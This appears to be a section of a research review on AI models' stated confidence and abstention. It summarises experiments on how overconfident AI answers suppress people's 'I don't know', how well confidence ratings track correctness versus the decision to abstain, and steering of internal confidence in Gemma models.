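*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI model the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong.

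In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while those with access declined 6% and 3%. For the other three experiments, the table gives the results for participants who had no money at stake. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the other figures.

| Study | Declined: no AI | Declined: AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI | Wrong: no AI | Wrong: AI |
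|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% | 55% | 89% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% | 40% | 87% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% | 38% | 92% |

Access to AI turned "I don't know" into wrong answers and also lowered the share of right answers. That share fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when the researchers pooled the studies, so some people must have given up answers that they would have got right. In Study 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Among participants who had money at stake, it rose from 37.7 to 73.5.

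Those participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In Study 3, these incentives raised the share of declined questions from 2% to 8% among people with AI access, far below the 41% among people without it. By these figures, people with access lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without it.

Asking people to rate their confidence may have discouraged them from declining to answer. Study 2 was the only experiment that asked, and its participants without AI declined less often than those in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating encouraged guessing and dropped it from Study 3, where participants without AI declined nearly twice as often. The studies used separate groups of people, but the pattern resembles GPT-5 mini's behaviour in the I-CALM experiment, where asking for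 confidence led to more answers.

The main limitation of these experiments is that the AI was nearly always wrong. They don't show how often people would decline with a more reliable system or how people would respond if the AI itself said "I don't know".

#### Showing the AI's confidence

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that seeing an AI's confidence made people more overconfident. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimated their chance of being right. They could then revise both after seeing an AI's answer, its answer with its confidence, or nothing new. The AI answers came from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, which were all overconfident.

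The AI often helped on these questions, unlike on the film questions. Seeing its answer, with or without its confidence, raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their own confidence rose more. Overconfidence, which averaged about 4 points at the start, grew by 4.2 points among people who saw only the answer and by 7.6 among those who also saw the AI's confidence. Showing the AI's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further.

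When the AI's confidence was displayed, people who had been unsure of their own answers became more accurate, by 11.9 points, but also more overconfident, by 14.1. People who had started out more confident showed no clear change in either. Answers the AI rated between 80% and 90%, its less confident ones, didn't improve people's accuracy but still made them more overconfident. People seem to have taken a rating of 80% as a reason to trust the answer, although for these models it should have made them doubt it. A critique that raises a model's rating without improving its answer would probably make this overconfidence worse.

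#### Wrong answers satisfy people more than refusals

People also tend to prefer a wrong answer to no answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people each rate 18 AI responses, some right and some wrong, on topics such as health, law and finance. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals.

Participants were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong ones, then refusals, and the reported gaps imply average ratings of about 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4 on a five-point scale. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, so they weren't simply fooled. They preferred a doubtful answer to a refusal, at least when nothing depended on it. If developers train a model on ratings like these, they may reward it for converting abstentions into answers even when the answers are wrong.

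Participants rated the answers of a system that refused some questions as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. When the system refused two questions, a short explanation, such as that it had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. The explanation had no significant effect when the system refused four.

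## Does stated confidence reflect what a model knows?

A model's stated confidence often only weakly predicts whether its answer is right. In the most direct test so far, it was a better predictor of whether the model would later show its answer to a user or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

### Two standards for confidence

Calibration compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. A second standard, *faithfulness*, compares stated confidence with the model's internal uncertainty. Suppose a model says a scientist was born on 14 March. Asked the same question 20 more times, it gives that date 12 times and other dates 8 times. A stated confidence of 60% would be faithful, even if 14 March is wrong.

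Faithfulness and calibration can conflict. A model that gives the same wrong date on every attempt would have to state high confidence to be faithful and low confidence to be calibrated. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that methods designed to improve calibration can reduce faithfulness.

They used a measure that Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced in 2024 for uncertainty expressed in words. It splits a response into separate claims and gives each claim two scores from 0 to 1. *Decisiveness* is how certain the wording sounds, and *intrinsic confidence* is the share of repeated attempts that agree with the claim. Then

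faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|.

In the birthday example, the flat statement "He was born on 14 March" has a decisiveness of 1 and an intrinsic confidence of 0.6, so it scores 0.6. A hedge that readers take to mean "60% likely" would score 1.

Some models are internally certain more often than others, so their unhedged answers are faithful more often. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) explains that researchers allow for this by averaging faithfulness scores at each level of intrinsic confidence, then across the levels. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this measure. The formula gives 0.5 to a model that never hedges and 0.75 to one that hedges every answer to the same middling degree. Current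 scores are therefore poor, and even a somewhat higher score wouldn't prove that a model hedges more when it is less certain.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets and found that a general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their own confidence and include it in their answers worked better, improving faithfulness by up to 61%. These prompts resemble self-critique, but the model receives them before it answers, and they are mainly meant to change how certain the answer sounds.

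The benefit may not extend to reasoning models. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven models and found that these prompts did not reliably help them, and that reasoning training alone did not improve faithfulness. The results also depended on how the researchers measured internal confidence. Three methods gave different results for the same reasoning traces, so a model may have no single internal level of certainty for its stated confidence to match.

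Training can change how certain a model sounds without changing its answers, so a change in stated confidence is not, by itself, evidence of a change in knowledge. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled a model's answers, added hedges that reflected how much the answers varied, and trained the model on the result. After training, the model's hedges matched this variation more closely, while its mix of answers stayed the same.

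### Ratings compared with token probabilities

Faithfulness also matters when a model states its confidence as a number. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, the researchers compared each rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

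Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Part of the problem is that ratings cluster near the top of the scale. If a model rates almost every answer between 8 and 10, its ratings do little to distinguish them. Models trained to follow instructions also had a higher calibration error (0.287) than base models, which lack that training (0.191).

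The relationship was stronger on TriviaQA, whose short factual questions are closer to the birthday example. There the models answered in their own words, so the researchers sampled five answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how much they varied. Across ten instruction-trained models, the correlation between stated confidence and agreement among the samples averaged about 0.40 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.59. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, the average was only about 0.08.

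Even badly calibrated confidence ratings can be useful for comparing answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and chose the most common answer, which was correct 73.1% of the time. When they asked the model to rate its confidence and weighted each answer by its rating, accuracy rose to 78.3%. This was a small test on one model, but it suggests that stated confidence is not just noise.

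#### What changes the rating

Asking for a confidence rating did not make the models more accurate. Zhang and colleagues repeated the eight tasks without the request and adjusted the scores so that guessing earned 0 and perfect accuracy earned 1. Instruction-trained models scored 0.367 with the request and 0.370 without it. Base models scored 0.405 or 0.413 with the request, depending on the wording, and 0.405 without it. The prompts required an answer to every question, so these results don't conflict with the I-CALM experiment, where asking for confidence changed how often GPT-5 mini answered.

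Other changes to the prompt did raise the ratings. The researchers tested three models by putting a remark before the question. The remark either criticised the model's previous answer, called it perfect, or was irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The table shows the average rating and the correlation between the ratings and token-probability confidence.

| Added text | Average rating (0–10) | Correlation |
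|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised the rating and weakened its link with token probabilities. The increases were small, at most 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, but neither praise nor a comment about a toaster gives a model new evidence about the question. The instruction to report internal probabilities had no significant effect on either measure.

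Unlike a critique, these remarks came before the model had answered the question. Zhang and colleagues did not test ratings of a finished answer, which they list as future work. Their results show that conversational text can raise stated confidence without good reason, but not how much a critique of a particular answer would raise it.

### Confidence and the later decision

If ratings are only loosely tied to token probabilities, they might reflect something else. Kumaran tested whether the ratings predict what a model does with its answer. Many of the figures on withheld answers come from this experiment, though it was mainly about confidence.

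Each model answered a question, then rated how likely its answer was to be right. It gave the rating in response to a separate prompt containing the question and its answer, before abstaining had been mentioned. The labels ran from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and models that answered without reasoning also gave a number from 0 to 100. The model then chose whether to show the answer to a user or abstain.

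Kumaran could then compare how well the same rating predicted two outcomes, whether the answer was right and whether the model later abstained. The difference between them is the *decision–truth gap*:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Averaged over 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted the model's decision substantially better than it predicted correctness, with a gap of 0.16. For token-probability confidence, the average gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study counts Qwen 3 235B twice among its eight models because it ran both with and without reasoning.

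The next table shows how well each kind of confidence matched correctness in the four models that answered without reasoning. "Stated" means the labelled ratings, and "token" means token-probability confidence.

| Test and model | AUROC: stated | AUROC: token | ECE: stated | ECE: token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.623 | 0.246 | 0.041 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.660 | 0.351 | 0.026 |
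| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.742 | 0.244 | 0.019 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.734 | 0.268 | 0.055 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | 0.597 | 0.671 | 0.087 | 0.058 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | 0.637 | 0.800 | 0.316 | 0.071 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.615 | 0.728 | 0.408 | 0.046 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 235B | 0.645 | 0.714 | 0.311 | 0.064 |

On SimpleQA, the stated ratings were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities did better in every row. The comparison of calibration errors unfairly favours token probabilities, because Kumaran adjusted them with temperature scaling fitted on separate questions but didn't adjust the stated ratings. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem, because AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the adjustment was meant to correct only the level of confidence.

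### Could a noisy estimate explain the gap?

A decision–truth gap doesn't prove that stated confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. A model might estimate that chance poorly, report the estimate as its stated confidence and abstain whenever the estimate is below 70%. Its stated confidence would then predict the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If it predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.6, the gap would be 0.4, even though the model was estimating only its chance of being right.

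Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of each rating that token-probability confidence could account for. Suppose answers with a token-probability confidence of 60% usually receive a rating of 75, but one receives 90. The extra 15 points are the *residual*. Kumaran argues that if token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness and the rest of the rating is random noise, the residual should predict neither correctness nor the decision.

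The residual did predict the decision. For the labelled ratings, its median AUROC was 0.64 for the decision and 0.49, no better than chance, for correctness. In the reverse analysis, Kumaran removed the part of token-probability confidence that the ratings could account for, and the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). The ratings therefore contain information that predicts the decision but not correctness.

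This doesn't fully rule out the simpler explanation, because the test treats the noise as affecting only the rating. The same mistaken estimate could influence both the rating and the decision. For example, if a scientist's name resembles a more famous one, the model might overestimate the chance that a wrong date is right, and so rate it higher and be more willing to show it to the user. The residual would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found. The analysis shows that the rating and the decision share a component unrelated to correctness, but can't establish whether that component is a readiness to commit or a shared error in judging the answer. Either way, the user sees a higher rating on an answer that is no more likely to be right.

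#### Reasoning models

The gap also appeared in models that reasoned before answering. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.16. However, token probabilities are a weaker measure for these models, because by the end of a long reasoning trace the model has often settled on an answer and gives it a probability close to 1, even if it expressed doubts earlier. On two of the tests, Kumaran tried to reduce this problem by measuring the probabilities shortly before the end of the trace.

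Stated confidence then predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven combinations where both were available. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for token probabilities. A user of a reasoning model may therefore have no better signal of correctness than the model's stated confidence, even though it is more informative about the decision than about correctness.

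Every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong, so a confidence rating that tracks whether a model abstains also gives some indirect information about accuracy.

### Reading and changing the signal inside Gemma

Kumaran also looked for the source of the ratings inside two open Google models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Kumaran trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the numbers each model computed just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. One probe was trained to predict whether the answer was right, and another whether the model would later withhold it.

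In Gemma 4, the decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, but the correctness probe only 0.66. Stated ratings and token probabilities together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the internal numbers contained information about the decision that neither measure captured. Gemma 3 gave similar results (0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness). At the end of the question, before Gemma 4 had seen the options or its answer, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of the signal seems to depend on the answer, not just the question.

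A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kumaran tested whether this signal affects behaviour by using *steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal numbers as it runs. The pattern was the average difference in these numbers between answers Gemma 4 had rated highly and those it had rated poorly. Kumaran removed the part that overlapped with token-probability confidence, then added the rest while the model was deciding whether to abstain.

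Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. A pattern specific to token-probability confidence also changed the abstention rate, so stated confidence isn't the only influence on the decision. Kumaran ran this test only on Gemma 4, because the two patterns were too similar in Gemma 3 to separate. The result suggests that the confidence rating and the decision to abstain draw partly on the same internal state. It doesn't show that writing down a high rating causes the model to commit.

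### Raising confidence without adding knowledge

An earlier steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues shows how changing internal confidence affects accuracy. They asked Gemma 3 27B to answer 500 SimpleQA questions, each with four answer options and a fifth for abstaining. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The table gives the results for the strongest steering in each direction, and its last two columns are calculated from the others.

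| Steering | Abstained | Answered accuracy | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 20% | 14% |
| Towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 50% | 43% |

Moving from the lowest to the highest setting added answers on almost 60% of the questions, and about half of the added answers were right. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, the total score barely changed. These are net figures, and the questions were multiple-choice. The added answers would probably be less accurate on open questions. Still, this is strong evidence that a change in internal confidence can turn abstentions into answers without new information about the question.

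The size of the effect needs some caution, because the steering pattern may include a direct tendency to avoid the abstention option as well as confidence in an answer. The researchers built the pattern by contrasting questions on which Gemma strongly preferred a real option to abstaining with questions on which that preference was weak. They attributed about 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. Kumaran's later steering test avoids part of this problem, because its pattern came from ratings collected before the model was told that it could abstain.

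Without any steering, confidence also predicted abstention in the other models the team tested. For GPT-4o, when token-probability confidence rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of abstaining fell by about 12 points. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, although stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers.

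### Delegation without a confidence rating

A model's confidence rating might poorly reflect a good internal signal of what it knows. To test for such a signal, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) judged models by their choices instead of asking how confident they were. In the *Delegate Game*, a model first sees how well a simulated teammate performs on practice questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

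Models could also do well by passing on questions that look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. Many models were still more likely to pass on questions they had got wrong in an earlier test, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Decisions to pass were more closely related to how evenly a model had spread its token probabilities over the options, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

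A model can detect its uncertainty and still decide badly when to delegate or abstain. Some models almost never handed questions to a teammate, even one that had answered every practice question correctly. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same line of research, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. The general pattern was the same when the models had no teammate but could skip questions. How often a model abstains may therefore depend on how much certainty it requires before answering, as well as on how much it knows.

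Ackerman's *Second Chance Game* is closer to a request for revision. Ackerman tells a model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks it to choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to predict what it would have answered. In a control version, Ackerman instead tells the model that its response was lost and asks it to choose again. Many recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but Ackerman could rule out other strategies, such as picking at random, on both sets of questions only for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1.

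Self-critique after an abstention poses a similar problem. A model that has replied only "I don't know" has to produce a birthday before it can check one, and these results suggest that only some models can reliably anticipate an answer that isn't in the conversation.

### What a higher rating after critique could mean

Kumaran's results suggest that when a model's confidence in a birthday rises from 70% to 90% after a critique, the critique may have made the model more willing to commit to the date rather than turned up better evidence. This is an inference, because Kumaran's experiment included no critique and measured each rating only once. It fits the finding that even irrelevant remarks can raise a rating, though those remarks came before the answer.

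The inference is weaker where a critique can check the answer, as in the logic problems Stav and colleagues tested, because higher confidence may then be justified. A jump from 70% to 90% for a remembered birthday is more suspect, particularly if the critique cites no new fact.

An experiment could test the inference by adding a critique to Kumaran's design. The model would rate an answer and choose whether to show it to the user, then do both again after a critique. A control group would be prompted a second time without a critique. The answer would stay fixed, so its accuracy couldn't change. If critique mainly increases readiness to commit, ratings should rise for both right and wrong answers, and the model should show more of both. If critique helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones, ratings should rise for right answers and fall for wrong ones.
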